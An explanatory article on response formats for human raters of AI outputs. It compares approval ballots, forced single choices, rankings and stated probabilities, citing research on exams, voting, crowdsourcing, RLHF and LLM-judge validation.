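# Approval Ballots and Forced Single Choices for Human Raters of AI Outputs

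## What are approval ballots and forced single choices?

An approval ballot lets a person mark any number of the options. A forced single choice requires the person to pick exactly one, with no way to indicate that several would do. Exams, elections and surveys use both formats. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) also have to choose between them when they hire people, called raters, to judge what their systems produce. Raters often know enough to rule out some options but not enough to settle on one.

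Suppose a developer asks a rater to judge a chatbot's four candidate answers to the prompt "Which planet in the solar system has the shortest day?": Earth, Venus, Jupiter and Saturn. The rater remembers that the giant planets spin fast, which rules out Earth and Venus, but is unsure between Jupiter and Saturn and leans slightly towards Jupiter.

| Candidate answer | Forced single choice ("Pick the correct answer") | Approval ballot ("Mark every answer that could be correct") |
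|---|---|---|
| Jupiter | marked | marked |
| Saturn | – | marked |
| Earth | – | – |
| Venus | – | – |

Jupiter is right, so the forced single choice did no harm here, though the developer cannot distinguish this rater from one who knew the answer. If the rater had leant slightly towards Saturn, the developer would have received a wrong answer and would not have known that the rater had correctly ruled out two planets and still thought Jupiter possible. The rater's approval ballot would be the same in either case.

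### Where the ratings go

Developers use judgments like these in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a family of methods for adjusting a language model after its first training on large amounts of text. That first training teaches the model to continue text plausibly, and it reproduces harmful patterns along with useful ones. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, breaks the adjustment into four steps:

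1. Raters judge several possible outputs against some criterion, such as harmfulness.
2. Where more than one rater judged the same output, the developer combines their judgments, for instance by majority rule.
3. The developer uses the result to build a reward model, a second model that can give a score to any output, including outputs no rater has seen.
4. Reinforcement learning changes the language model so that it produces high-scoring outputs more often.

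Some methods are shorter. Direct Preference Optimization, for example, trains the language model on the raters' preferences without a separate reward model.

Human ratings are also used in evaluation. Many developers now use an LLM judge, a language model that stands in for human raters, to score the outputs of other systems, and they check the judge against a sample of human ratings. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) describes two common kinds of rating task. In one, the rater grades a single output, often with Yes or No. In the other, the rater compares two outputs and reports a win, a tie or a loss. Without the option of a tie, the comparison is the smallest possible forced single choice.

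The developer chooses the response format at step 1. Coyne lists this choice (yes-or-no assent, rankings or free text, among others) with the wording of the instructions as decisions a developer must make, and cites a considerable literature showing that tiny changes of wording can substantially shift people's answers. Every later step depends on both choices. The developer can fit a reward model only to the responses raters were able to give, so if the format gives raters no way to express doubt, their doubt is lost before training starts.

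### What a rater with partial knowledge believes

Partial knowledge is a state of belief that rules out some options, or makes them less likely, without settling on one. For a question with B options, a rater's belief can be written as probabilities p₁, p₂, …, p_B, one for each option being the right one, which add up to 1. The option with the highest probability is the mode of the rater's belief, and the set of all options with a probability above zero is its support. If the planet rater's beliefs are 0.55 for Jupiter, 0.45 for Saturn and zero for the other two, the mode is Jupiter and the support is Jupiter and Saturn.

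Shah, Zhou and Peres (2015), in *Approval Voting and Incentives in Crowdsourcing*, distinguish the formats by which part of their beliefs raters report. In a forced single choice, raters report the mode, which is the option they think most likely to be right. On an approval ballot they report the support, which is every option they give any chance of being right, and so the smallest set they are certain contains the right answer. Taken literally, the support includes an option the rater gives a one-in-a-thousand chance. Few people would mark such an option, and Shah and colleagues assume that beliefs are coarser, with each probability either zero or above some fixed minimum.

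A developer could ask raters for the probabilities themselves. Poizner, Nicewander and Gettys (1978), in *Alternative Response and Scoring Methods for Multiple-Choice Items*, give the example of a vocabulary test that asks which of five words is closest in meaning to "whelp". A test taker might put 0.60 on "puppy", 0.40 on "duck" and nothing on "snail", "scratch" or "grindstone". They point out that under right-or-wrong scoring, a test taker with partial knowledge gets the same score as someone who knows nothing if the answer is wrong, and the same score as someone who knows everything if it is correct.

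Probabilities solve that problem, but the method needs a carefully built scoring formula. If the score simply rises in proportion to the reported probability, a test taker does best by putting 1.0 on the favourite. The method also has to be taught. Poizner and colleagues wrote four pages of instructions and tried them on 32 psychology students, who then got an average of 7.59 out of 8 questions about the method right, so people can learn it. But a rater who judges hundreds of outputs would have to produce a full set of numbers for every one. An approval ballot takes much less work because the rater only separates the "possible" answers from the "ruled out" ones.

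### Two instructions, two meanings

So far an approval has meant "this could be the right answer", but it can also mean "this answer is acceptable". For example, a rater might see the prompt "Write a two-line birthday message for a colleague" with the instruction "Mark every answer that is acceptable". The rater reads four messages and marks the first two. The marks are the same as on the ballot about planets, but this rater is sure that the first two messages are good and the other two fall short.

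*Statistical reasoning with set-valued information* (Couso and Dubois, 2014) examines this ambiguity in a more general setting. The set of languages a person speaks is an "ontic" set, because all its members belong to it together and the set itself is the fact of interest. A range of dates within which some president must have been born is an "epistemic" set, because only one date is true and the range describes what its writer knew. One way to tell them apart is to ask whether learning more could shrink the set. Looking up the president's birthday can shrink the range to a single day, but looking things up can't reduce the number of languages a polyglot speaks. In the same way, a rater who consulted an astronomy book would cut the planet ballot down to one mark but would have no reason to change the birthday ballot.

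The difference also affects how the labels are counted. Suppose a rater can label each of 100 chatbot outputs "safe", "unsafe", or both, and marks 60 only "safe", 15 only "unsafe", and 25 both. The count of unsafe outputs is 40 if it includes those marked both, and 15 if it doesn't.

If the instruction was "mark every label that could be correct", and each output really is either safe or unsafe, then between 15 and 40 outputs are unsafe, because the 25 doubtful ones could all fall on either side. This assumes that the rater never ruled out the true label. In the general rule that Couso and Dubois set out, the lower bound for a group of values adds up the sets that lie wholly inside the group, and the upper bound adds up all the sets that overlap with it. Counting each doubtful output as half unsafe would give 27.5, but that requires an assumption the rater never made.

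If the instruction was "mark every label that is acceptable", 40 is the exact number of outputs for which this rater finds "unsafe" an acceptable label, including those where the rater also marked other labels. An analyst who has the 100 ballots but not the instruction cannot know whether 40 is an exact count or only the top of a range.

Which instruction to use depends on whether the task has one right answer. "Mark all that could be correct" suits factual questions, naming things in images, and any classification in which each item belongs to one category. "Mark all that are acceptable" suits summaries, advice, tone and most creative writing, where several outputs can be good at once. *A Subset Selection Technique for Scoring Items on a Multiple Choice Test* (Gibbons, Olkin and Sobel, 1979) also covers a case in between, where a question has more than one right answer and the number of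 right answers is known. If exactly two of four programs run without error and a rater marks three, the third mark indicates doubt, although the first two might not.

The instruction also determines what an empty or full ballot means. If raters are told that one option must be right, an empty ballot contradicts the instruction and a full ballot gives the developer no information. If they are asked which options are acceptable, both ballots are informative, because an empty one means all four are bad and a full one means all four are good. These judgments depend on the rater's acceptability threshold, which is how good an output must be before that rater approves it. Two raters who would rank the four birthday messages in the same order can still cast different ballots because one has a higher threshold.

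A response set is an approval ballot cast over ratings instead of outputs. In the design that Guerdan and colleagues describe, a rater asked whether an output is toxic is told to select every reasonable option, and may answer Yes, No, or both. A rater could find both reasonable because the output is toxic in one cultural context and harmless in another, or because the rater does not know a slang word in it. Guerdan and colleagues are mostly concerned with the first case, where the item or criterion allows more than one correct rating. They note that a developer could get the same information from a single choice by adding a "Maybe" option and telling raters always to use it when both Yes and No are reasonable. This works for two options, but four candidate answers would require eleven additional options, one for every combination of two or more.

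### From crossed-out answers to crowdsourced labels

The idea dates back to at least 1953, when the psychologist Clyde Coombs remarked that people taking multiple-choice tests commonly feel sure that some of the alternatives are wrong and guess among the rest. Coombs proposed having them "cross out all the alternatives which they consider wrong", as quoted by Shah and colleagues. The remaining alternatives are the support of the test taker's belief, identified by elimination. Later experiments by Coombs and others found clear signs that test takers have such partial information.

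*Addressing the Shortcomings of Traditional Multiple-Choice Tests* (Otoyo and Bush, 2018) traces the version in which test takers mark every answer they think possible to work by Dressel and Schmid in the same year. Test designers wanted to give credit for partial knowledge, which the older format left to lucky guesses. The paper illustrates this with a chess problem that offers four moves. An intermediate player can rule out two of them but cannot choose between the other two in the time available. On an ordinary test, this player guesses and earns half a mark on average. The newer format conventionally gives three marks for the right answer and subtracts one for each wrong answer marked, so a player who marks both remaining moves gets two marks out of three, or 0.67.

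Approval voting in elections came later, apparently without drawing on the testing literature. Several analysts proposed it independently in the 1970s, according to *Approval Voting and the Good Society* (Brams, 1993). The best-known early analysis is *Approval Voting* (Brams and Fishburn, 1978). Voters may vote for as many candidates as they wish, with at most one vote for each and no ranking, and the candidate with the most votes wins. With m candidates, a voter has 2ᵐ − 1 effectively different ballots, since voting for everyone has the same effect on the result as abstaining. The ordinary system of one vote per person allows m + 1, counting abstention. With four candidates, a voter therefore has fifteen options under approval voting and five under the ordinary system.

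Brams and Fishburn's main example is the 1970 U.S. Senate race in New York. The conservative James Buckley won with 39 percent of the vote, while two more liberal candidates, Richard Ottinger and Charles Goodell, split the rest, 37 percent to 24. They cite an estimate that Goodell, who came last, would have won under approval voting with about 59 percent, against about 55 percent for each of the others. The estimate is reconstructed, since nobody cast approval ballots, but it gives an idea of how much the ballot format alone might change a result.

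Elections have no correct answer for voters to be unsure about, so an approval there reflects what the voter would accept. Voters still have to choose a threshold. Brams and Fishburn show that a voter who prefers candidate a to b and b to c can sensibly approve a alone or both a and b, and that the order of preference does not determine which. Approval voting spread mainly through professional bodies. Kellogg School of Management's *Approval Voting* lists the Mathematical Association of America and the American Statistical Association among those that adopted it to elect their officers. It also mentions a reverse form used in many Soviet elections, where voters could only cross names off a list, much as Coombs had wanted test takers to do.

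Crowdsourcing, the practice of paying many people online to label data for machine learning, brought the testing and voting traditions together. Shah, Zhou and Peres took the name "approval voting" from elections and its meaning from exams, with workers marking every label that could be correct. In their example, two workers look at a photograph of a cheetah. One is torn between "cheetah" and "leopard", the other between "cheetah" and "jaguar". If each must choose one label, they may answer "leopard" and "jaguar", and the correct label gets no votes. With approval ballots, "cheetah" gets two votes and each wrong label gets one. Shah and colleagues paired the ballot with a payment rule that rewards workers for marking exactly the labels they consider possible, since a worker on a flat fee could mark every label.

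### A warning about "forced choice"

Guerdan and colleagues use "forced choice" for a format in which the rater must select a single option. Survey researchers use the term for nearly the opposite, a format that asks a separate yes-or-no question about every option. Smyth, Dillman and colleagues (2006), in *Comparing Check-All and Forced-Choice Question Formats in Web Surveys*, compare this with the "check-all" format, which is an approval ballot. Stern, Bilgen and Rookey (2012), in *Toward Understanding Response Sequence in Check-All-That-Apply Web Survey Questions*, describe the forced-choice format as a pair of buttons beside each item, such as "used" and "not used". Smyth, Christian and Dillman (2008) note that telephone interviewers commonly use this format, reading the options out one at a time, while mail and web surveys present the same question as a list to tick.

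A plainer name for that format is item-by-item yes/no. The respondent must answer about each option but can say yes to all of them, which a forced single choice doesn't allow. Respondents have to say no to options they don't endorse, whereas on an approval ballot they leave those options blank. A blank can mean that the rater rejected the option or never read it.

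## What do approvals reveal that single choices hide, and what do they lose?

Two unsure raters can together identify the right answer. In an example from Shah and colleagues, one rater was torn between "cheetah" and "leopard" and the other between "cheetah" and "jaguar", so the correct label, "cheetah", was the only one they shared. How often the developer finds that answer depends on whether the ballot lets raters approve several labels or makes them choose one.

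### Raters who rule out different options

Suppose each rater is evenly torn and settles a forced single choice by tossing a coin. The developer uses plurality, the rule that the label with the most votes wins, and breaks ties at random. Four results are equally likely:

| First rater picks | Second rater picks | Chance that plurality returns "cheetah" |
|---|---|---|
| cheetah | cheetah | 1 |
| cheetah | jaguar | 1/2 |
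| leopard | cheetah | 1/2 |
| leopard | jaguar | 0 |

The average is 1/2, the same as for one rater flipping a coin, so the developer gained nothing by hiring the second rater. The same is true even if the raters lean one way. If each picks "cheetah" with probability q, independently of the other, plurality returns it with probability q² + ½ · 2q(1 − q) = q. With approval ballots, the developer finds the right answer every time.

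Single choices become more accurate with more raters. If four raters each hesitate between "cheetah" and a different wrong label, and each chooses by coin toss, plurality picks "cheetah" 75% of the time. Approvals identified "cheetah" with two raters, so part of their advantage here is that they need fewer raters. The advantage disappears if all the raters hesitate between the same two labels. Approvals then tie, coin tosses favour neither label, and both formats are right half the time.

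In *Eliciting and Learning with Soft Labels from Every Annotator*, Collins, Bhatt and Weller (2022) asked 248 people to label photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images in ten categories. Earlier annotators had disagreed on most of the images used. Participants named the most probable category and, if they wished, a second one. Their first choice matched the official label about 84% of the time, and one of their two choices matched it 92% of the time. So in about half of the cases where a forced single choice would have missed the official label, the participant had put that label second.

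### Raters who share a lean

Suppose every rater has seen the same evidence and gives option A a 70% chance of being right and option B 30%. The raters are well calibrated, so the answers they give a 70% chance are right 70% of the time. On a forced single choice they all pick A, and the developer is right 70% of the time. If they instead approve every option they think could be right, A and B tie, and a random tie-break is right only half the time (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.3). Hiring more raters changes neither figure, because they would all have the same evidence.

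Approvals do even worse compared with single choices if the raters have independent evidence. Suppose each rater independently has a 70% chance of favouring the right answer, and gives the answer they don't favour a 30% chance of being right. The majority of three single choices is right 78% of the time, and this figure keeps rising as raters are added. *The Surprising Effectiveness of SP Voting with Partial Preferences* (Hosseini, Mandal and Puhan, 2024) describes this result, Condorcet's jury theorem, as the formal basis for the wisdom of crowds. The theorem requires independent opinions and raters who are each right more than half the time. If raters instead approve every answer they think possible, the two answers tie however many raters take part, because no ballot shows which answer the rater favours.

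One rater who marks only A is enough to break the tie, though. *Truth-tracking via Approval Voting* (Allouche, Lang and Yger, 2021) gives smaller ballots more weight, but this makes no difference when every ballot is the same size. The developer could instead ask raters to mark only the options to which they give more than some fixed probability, a version that Shah and colleagues also analyse. With a cut-off of 35%, all the raters in this example would mark A alone, and approvals would match single choices at 70%.

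With a cut-off, however, the developer can no longer distinguish a rater who is 70% sure of A from one who is certain. A rater who gives each of four options 25% marks nothing. If the cut-off is 50% or more, no rater can mark two options, so the ballot becomes a single choice that raters may skip.

Single choices give the better answer in the 70/30 case, but they make it look far more certain than it is, because the developer sees a unanimous vote for A. Collins and colleagues describe a more extreme case in which every annotator is 51% sure of one label and 49% sure of another. They all report the first label, and the resulting data look the same as data from annotators who had no doubt. Approval ballots would show that both labels were still possible, but not which one the annotators thought more likely, because approvals record which options raters have ruled out and not how they rank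 the rest.

The same loss occurs when raters are asked which outputs are acceptable. If every rater accepts two birthday messages but prefers the first, the two tie on approvals, even though every rater would pick the first in a forced single choice. If some raters are stricter than others, approvals can recover part of the order, because a stricter rater may approve only the better message.

### How single choices mix different populations

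In a large group of raters, some will have settled on one answer and others will find several reasonable. Guerdan and colleagues model what happens when a developer asks such a group for single choices. They start from the raters' response sets, which for a question like "Is this output toxic?" can be Yes only, No only, or both. The basic model has three parts:

- θ is the distribution over response sets, the share of raters who hold each one.
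- F is a matrix that describes how raters pick one option from a set. It has a column for each response set and a row for each option, and each entry is the probability that a rater with that response set picks that option.
- O is the resulting single-choice distribution, the share of raters who pick each option.

The three are connected by the equation O = Fθ. Suppose that 20% of raters hold Yes only, 50% hold No only, and 30% hold both. If the raters who hold both split evenly when they have to pick one, the single choices are:

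- Yes: 1 × 0.20 + 0 × 0.50 + 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.35
- No: 0 × 0.20 + 1 × 0.50 + 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.65

With approval ballots, Yes would get 20% + 30% = 50% and No would get 50% + 30% = 80%. These add up to more than 100% because the 30% of raters who hold both answers count towards each.

The difference can change what a developer does with the output. Guerdan and colleagues note that Civil Comments, a dataset of online comments rated for toxicity, uses a 50% cut-off for counting a comment as toxic. By that standard, the output in the example is toxic on approvals, which just reach the cut-off at 50%, but not on single choices (35%).

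The developer also can't work backwards from the single choices. The table compares the population in the example with two others that would produce exactly the same single choices, again with even splitting:

| | Example | Nobody holds both | Most raters hold both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes only | 20% | 35% | 0% |
| No only | 50% | 65% | 30% |
| Both | 30% | 0% | 70% |
| **Single choices, Yes / No** | **35 / 65** | **35 / 65** | **35 / 65** |
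| Approvals of Yes | 50% | 35% | 70% |
| Approvals of No | 80% | 65% | 100% |

If no rater approves both answers, the 35/65 split reflects a real disagreement between two camps. In the right-hand column, no rater rejects No, and most of the apparent disagreement comes from raters who accept both answers and pick one at random. A developer might consult the two camps separately in the first case, for example, and rewrite the question in the second.

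The table assumes that the developer knows how the undecided raters split. If the developer doesn't know, the range is even wider. The share of raters who find Yes reasonable could be anywhere from 35% to 100%, because all the raters who picked No might have found Yes reasonable too.

### When response sets can be recovered

Guerdan and colleagues prove that θ can be identified from O if and only if the rating task is fully specified, assuming that raters make no mistakes and that each option on its own is a possible response set. They call a task fully specified if it offers as many options as there are response sets a rater could hold, and underspecified if it offers fewer. The Yes-or-No question is underspecified because it has two options for three response sets.

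The proof uses the columns of F. A rater who holds Yes only must pick Yes, so that column is (1, 0), and the column for No only is (0, 1). The column for both is some mixture of these two, such as (0.5, 0.5). With that mixture, O would stay the same if the 30% of raters who hold both were replaced by 15% who hold Yes only and 15% who hold No only. The developer couldn't tell these two populations apart from O, even by surveying more people and knowing F exactly.

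Adding an option for the missing response set solves this problem. With the defined "Maybe" option from earlier, raters would report 20% Yes, 50% No and 30% Maybe. A defined "Tie" option serves the same purpose when raters compare two outputs. The definition matters because a loosely worded option can mix populations again. For example, the Civil Comments options that Guerdan and colleagues list include "No/Unsure", which combines raters who think a comment is harmless with raters who can't tell.

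If a developer has already collected single choices, Guerdan and colleagues suggest re-rating a small subset of the items, collecting both a single choice and a response set for each. The developer can then estimate how many of the raters who picked No would also have marked Yes. In the example, this is 15 out of 65, or about 23%. Applying that rate to the 65% who picked No recovers the missing 15 percentage points of approval for Yes. In their experiments, they assume the rate is the same for every item in a task, which reduces the extra rating needed but could make the estimate misleading if some items are much more ambiguous than others.

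Two other simplifications affect how far the model applies to real raters. First, its simpler form leaves out rater error. The fuller form adds a second matrix for how often raters mark a different response set from the one they would settle on with care, so rater mistakes still affect what a developer can learn about θ from approval ballots. Second, the model assumes that people with the same response set pick from it in the same way, which Guerdan and colleagues acknowledge may not hold. For instance, cautious content moderators might pick "toxic" whenever in doubt, while other raters give the writer the benefit of the doubt.

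Differences like these matter most when a developer checks an LLM judge against people. Guerdan and colleagues construct an example with two judges, adapted here to a Yes-or-No question:

| | Yes only | No only | Both | Pick when both are reasonable | Single choices, Yes / No |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human raters | 40% | 50% | 10% | No | 40 / 60 |
| Judge Z | 0% | 60% | 40% | Yes | 40 / 60 |
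| Judge W | 40% | 50% | 10% | Yes | 50 / 50 |

On single choices, judge Z matches the human raters perfectly and judge W doesn't. But judge W has the same response sets as the humans and differs only in how it breaks ties, whereas judge Z's response sets never contain Yes alone. A developer who compared single choices would select the wrong judge. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) found such mistakes in experiments on 11 real rating tasks. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, they report that standard validation chose judges that performed up to 31% worse than those chosen with response sets.

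### How much each format can record

Formats can be compared by the number of different responses each allows. A format with n possible responses can carry at most log₂ n bits, where one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. With four options, a forced single choice allows four responses and carries at most 2 bits. An approval ballot allows fifteen, if raters must approve at least one option, and carries at most about 3.9 bits.

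These are upper limits, reached only if raters use every possible response equally often. If nobody ever marks more than two of the four options, only ten ballots remain in use and the maximum falls to 3.3 bits. Despite its higher maximum, an approval ballot can omit information that a single choice would give. If a rater marks both Jupiter and Saturn, a developer cannot tell which planet the rater would have picked.

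Rankings and stated probabilities can record the order that approvals lose. The table applies all four formats to the two examples from the start of this section. The only labels in the cheetah case are "cheetah", "leopard" and "jaguar". Raters who are evenly torn toss a coin wherever the format forces them to choose.

| Format | Possible responses with four options | Maximum bits | Right answer, cheetah case | Right answer, shared 70/30 case |
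|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forced single choice | 4 | 2.0 | 50% | 70% |
| Approval ballot | 15 | 3.9 | 100% | 50% |
| Full ranking | 24 | 4.6 | 83% | 70% |
| Probabilities in steps of 10% | 286 | 8.2 | 100% | 70% |

The ranking figures use the Borda count, which gives an option one point for every option ranked below it. Rankings recover the lean towards A in the 70/30 case, but they fall short in the cheetah case because they do not show which options a rater has ruled out. If the coin flips lead one rater to rank "leopard" first and the other to rank "jaguar" first, all three labels get two points, even though each rater had ruled one out.

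A developer could get both kinds of information by asking raters to rank only the options they consider possible, from most to least likely. With four options there are 64 such rankings, so each can carry up to 6 bits. In the cheetah case, though, the developer would still have to count the approvals before looking at the order.

### What rankings and probabilities cost

Hosseini and colleagues tested several formats for recovering the true order of 36 countries by population, 36 films by box-office earnings and 36 paintings by auction price. The participants were 432 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each question showed five items, and depending on the format, participants named the top item, marked a fixed number of top items without ordering them, or ranked all five. In most formats they also predicted how other participants would answer.

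The predictions allowed the researchers to use the "surprisingly popular" method, which favours answers that are more common than people predicted. It can identify the correct answer even when most people are wrong. For example, many people might believe that São Paulo is the capital of Brazil and expect others to agree. Those who know it is Brasília also expect most others to say São Paulo, so Brasília gets more votes than predicted.

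More detailed formats generally recovered the true order better. But with the better of Hosseini and colleagues' two methods, marking the top two items and predicting others' top two did about as well as ranking all the items and predicting others' full rankings, with no statistically significant difference. Participants also found the unordered sets less demanding.

This is encouraging for approvals, but unlike voters using ordinary approval ballots, participants had to mark a fixed number of items. Someone sure of one film still had to add another, and someone torn between four had to drop some. The study therefore shows that a developer can often do without raters' ranking of the items within a set, but it doesn't test whether raters can convey partial knowledge by choosing the size of the set.

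Stated probabilities do well in both worked examples. In the cheetah case, the two raters' probabilities average 50% for "cheetah" and 25% for each of the others. In the 70/30 case, the developer learns both the correct lean and the correct amount of doubt. The main drawback is that stated probabilities take longer to collect. Collins and colleagues asked for a probability for the most likely category, optionally a second category with its own probability, and a mark beside every category that the image definitely did not show. This took a median of 32 seconds per image, compared with about 1.8 seconds in an earlier project that collected one label per person for the same images.

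The extra detail reduced the number of people needed. Image classifiers trained on labels from about six annotators per image performed about as well as those trained on single labels from about 51. But six people spending 32 seconds each take 192 seconds per image, while 51 people spending 1.8 seconds each take about 92. Collins and colleagues conclude that the advantage is unclear after accounting for total time. Their method looks more attractive where qualified raters are scarce, as in medicine, than where a developer can easily hire fifty more people.

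To estimate how much the probabilities themselves contributed, they also used the same responses to simulate a simpler format, in which annotators only marked their top two categories and each counted equally. They estimated that this would take six people about 77 seconds per image instead of 192. On a measure of how far a classifier's predictions fell from human labels, where lower is better, the simpler format scored 1.300 and the full one 1.281, each with a margin of error of 0.06. Collins and colleagues took their results to show that probabilities provide useful extra information. But the difference is small compared with the margins of error, so marking two options may have captured most of the benefit in less than half the time.

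Guerdan and colleagues suggest that an approval ballot may take less effort than a single choice on a simple Yes-or-No question, because raters can mark both answers when they find it hard to decide between them. The effort probably grows with many options, because raters have to consider each one separately.

Probabilities also depend on raters using numbers in the same way. Collins and colleagues cite longstanding research on biases in people's probability judgments and warn that "50%" may not mean the same thing to different annotators. They argue that careful questioning can still produce reliable figures, and that forcing an unsure person to give one label only makes the problem worse. But they had to plan for participants who entered numbers outside 0 to 100, or who named a category as most probable and then marked it as definitely impossible.

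## Do people mark every option they consider possible?

The comparisons so far have assumed that raters who may mark several options will mark exactly the ones they consider possible. Researchers have studied how people use such formats in exams, in surveys and when narrowing down lists of options. Most people use the chance to express doubt, but they tend to leave out options they would have kept if asked about each one separately. None of these studies used AI outputs, and some apply to rating work better than others.

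### Exams that let students show doubt

In 1953, Coombs proposed that test takers cross out the answers they think are wrong. Coombs, Milholland and Womer (1956) reported that this method gave more reliable scores than ordinary marking, meaning that a student's result depended less on luck. Later comparisons were less clear-cut. *A comparative study of measures of partial knowledge in multiple-choice tests* (Ben-Simon, Budescu and Nevo, 1997) found that the results depended on the content of the test and that no method was best on every test.

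Vanderoost, Janssen and colleagues (2018) studied 683 medical students taking real final exams at KU Leuven in Belgium (*Elimination testing with adapted scoring reduces guessing and anxiety in multiple-choice assessments*). Each student took one exam in each of two formats, with five options per question. In the ordinary format, students picked one option or left the question blank, and they lost a quarter of a mark for a wrong answer. In the other format, they marked each option as "could be" or "cannot be". Students got a full mark if they ruled out all four wrong options and 3/8 of a mark if they kept the right answer and one wrong one. They lost a quarter of a mark if they ruled out the right answer.

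In each exam sitting, 95.5% to 98.4% of students used the second format to show doubt by keeping two or more options on at least one question. On average, they did so on 14.7% to 18.7% of questions. Compared with the ordinary format, blank answers fell by an average of 5.3 percentage points and single answers by 11.2. So about two-thirds of the doubt that students expressed would probably have looked like a definite answer in the ordinary format. Vanderoost and colleagues take the drop in single answers as indirect evidence of less guessing, since an answer sheet doesn't show who guessed. They did not assign students to formats at random, but one year group used the second format for paediatrics and the other for gynaecology, and the pattern was the same in both courses.

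Students probably had more doubt than they reported, because the scoring gave them no reason to keep two options when they favoured one. A student who was evenly torn between two options could expect 3/8 of a mark from keeping both, and the same from guessing (½ × 1 − ½ × ¼). A student who was 60% sure of one and 40% sure of the other could also expect 3/8 from keeping both, but 0.6 − 0.4 × ¼ = 0.5 from picking the favourite.

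The ordinary format also favoured students who were willing to guess. With a quarter-mark penalty, a student who can rule out one option gains on average by guessing, but cautious students still leave the question blank. In the first sitting of the gynaecology exam, women left an average of 8.4 of the 80 questions blank and men 6.6. In the "could be" format, women left 2.6 blank and men 2.8. Some earlier research had found women less willing to take risks in exams, although the evidence on how this affects their scores is mixed.

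The evidence on anxiety is weaker. About a quarter of the students answered a questionnaire after getting their grades. They rated their stress at 3.1 out of 5 with the new format and 3.6 with the ordinary one, but were neutral on average when asked directly whether the ordinary format was more stressful. They agreed strongly that the new format took more time.

These exams show that people can report partial knowledge option by option when they have a reason to. The Leuven students had an information session, an online practice module and four hours for each exam, and their grades depended on the result. Raters who judge hundreds of outputs for a fee have less reason to consider each option carefully, which is why Shah and colleagues tested payment rules on Mechanical Turk.

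### Tick lists against separate questions

Survey respondents are more like raters in this respect, because they have little at stake and can finish sooner by doing less. Smyth and colleagues ran 16 comparisons of tick lists with item-by-item yes/no questions in three surveys of Washington State University students, assigning the versions at random. The questions covered student life and offered 9 to 15 options. Students marked an average of 4.1 options per question on the tick lists and said yes to 5.0 when they had to answer yes or no to each. They chose more options in the yes/no version in all 16 comparisons, and the difference was statistically significant in 15.

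The gap between the number of items students ticked and the number they said yes to was smallest for some factual questions. Asked which of 13 possessions they had with them at university, students ticked an average of 6.4 and said yes to 6.7. The gap was largest when they judged which of 12 descriptions fitted the campus, where they ticked an average of 4.4 and said yes to 6.6. Rating an AI output is usually closer to judging a description than to recalling what one owns.

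The likely explanation is satisficing, or stopping at an answer that is good enough instead of looking for the best one. On a tick list, a respondent can mark the first few options that seem to fit and move on. The yes-or-no version makes that harder because every option needs an answer. The response times fit this explanation, since students took about two and a half times as long on the yes-or-no questions, more than the extra clicks seem to account for. Among students with tick lists, those who took longer than average marked 5.6 options and the rest marked 3.7. With yes-or-no questions, slow and fast respondents gave nearly the same number of yeses (5.2 and 5.0).

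The order of the options also mattered for students who hurried. Smyth and colleagues showed some tick lists in both the original and the reverse order. Students who took no longer than average usually favoured whichever options were near the top, but this pattern almost disappeared among slower students. About two-thirds of the students with tick lists were in the faster group.

Respondents may therefore leave a box unmarked because they overlooked the option or were undecided about it. This is a serious problem for an approval ballot, because the developer treats every blank as an option the rater ruled out. In the cheetah example, two raters with overlapping doubts identified the right label every time. If each rater instead fails to mark a random one in five of the labels they consider possible, roughly the shortfall in the student surveys, "cheetah" gets the most approvals about 77%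 of the time, counting ties as random picks. That is still better than the 50% from forced single choices, but the omissions remove about half of the approval ballot's advantage.

### Are the extra yeses accurate?

A higher count is not necessarily better, because an explicit yes-or-no question might encourage acquiescence, the tendency of some people to agree with whatever a question puts to them. Smyth and colleagues tested for this by adding a "neutral" or "don't know" button to two questions. If undecided students had been saying yes to be agreeable, the new button should have drawn answers away from "yes", but it didn't. However, the researchers had no outside records to check the answers against.

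The Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, tried to get around this problem by asking about unpleasant events. *When Online Survey Respondents Only Select Some That Apply* (Lau and Kennedy, 2019) describes the experiment, which Pew ran in the summer of 2018 with 4,581 US adults. Half got tick lists and half got a yes-or-no question about each of twelve events, such as losing a home to foreclosure. A larger share reported each event in the yes-or-no format, by an average of 8 percentage points. For example, 19% said a health insurer had denied them coverage, compared with 13% on the tick list, and 52% said a mechanic or home repairman had overcharged them, compared with 36%.

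Pew argues that people are more likely to hide such events than to invent them. Someone who has had treatment for addiction may well not tell a pollster, but few people would claim treatment they never had. If so, the higher figures are closer to the truth. The argument is reasonable, but it depends on an assumption about how people misreport, and nobody compared the answers with insurance or court records.

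Which format is more accurate also depends on the subject. In an earlier Pew experiment with 4,867 adults, 78% said yes when asked whether "honor and duty are my core values" described them well, while 44% ticked it on a list. People have reason to claim a flattering trait, so the higher figure could just as easily be the wrong one. Raters have no general reason to under-report that an AI output is acceptable, so Pew's argument for accuracy does not apply to them. Satisficing applies better, since it requires only that people want to save effort.

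The order of popularity changed much less than the percentages. Pew's six questions about personal experiences came out in the same order in both formats, and in the list of family experiences only two neighbouring items swapped places. A developer who wants to know which of four outputs raters like best may therefore get the same answer from either format, but one who uses a fixed cut-off may get different answers. For example, with the 50% cut-off that Civil Comments uses, "overcharged by a mechanic" would pass in one format and fail in the other.

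### A null result

Lewis and Sauro (2021), in *Comparison of Select-All-That-Apply Items with Yes/No Forced Choice Items*, found no such difference when both formats appeared as grids, with all the options together on the screen. They asked 201 people which well-known shopping websites they had used in the past year. People selected 54.06% of the sites on the tick list and 54.11% in the yes-or-no grid. In another survey of 260 people, the yes-or-no questions appeared one after another. The figures were 55.4% for the tick list and 58.5% for the yes-or-no questions, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Lewis and Sauro suggest that the large differences in earlier research may come from presenting the questions in a series.

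| Study | Questions about | Options per list | Yes-or-no layout | Extra yeses, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smyth and colleagues | student life | 9–15 | all options on one page | about 7 |
| Lau and Kennedy | unpleasant events | 6 | separate questions | 8 |
| Lewis and Sauro, first survey | websites used | 4 or 6 | grid | 0.05 |
| Lewis and Sauro, second survey | websites used | 4 or 6 | series | 3.1 |

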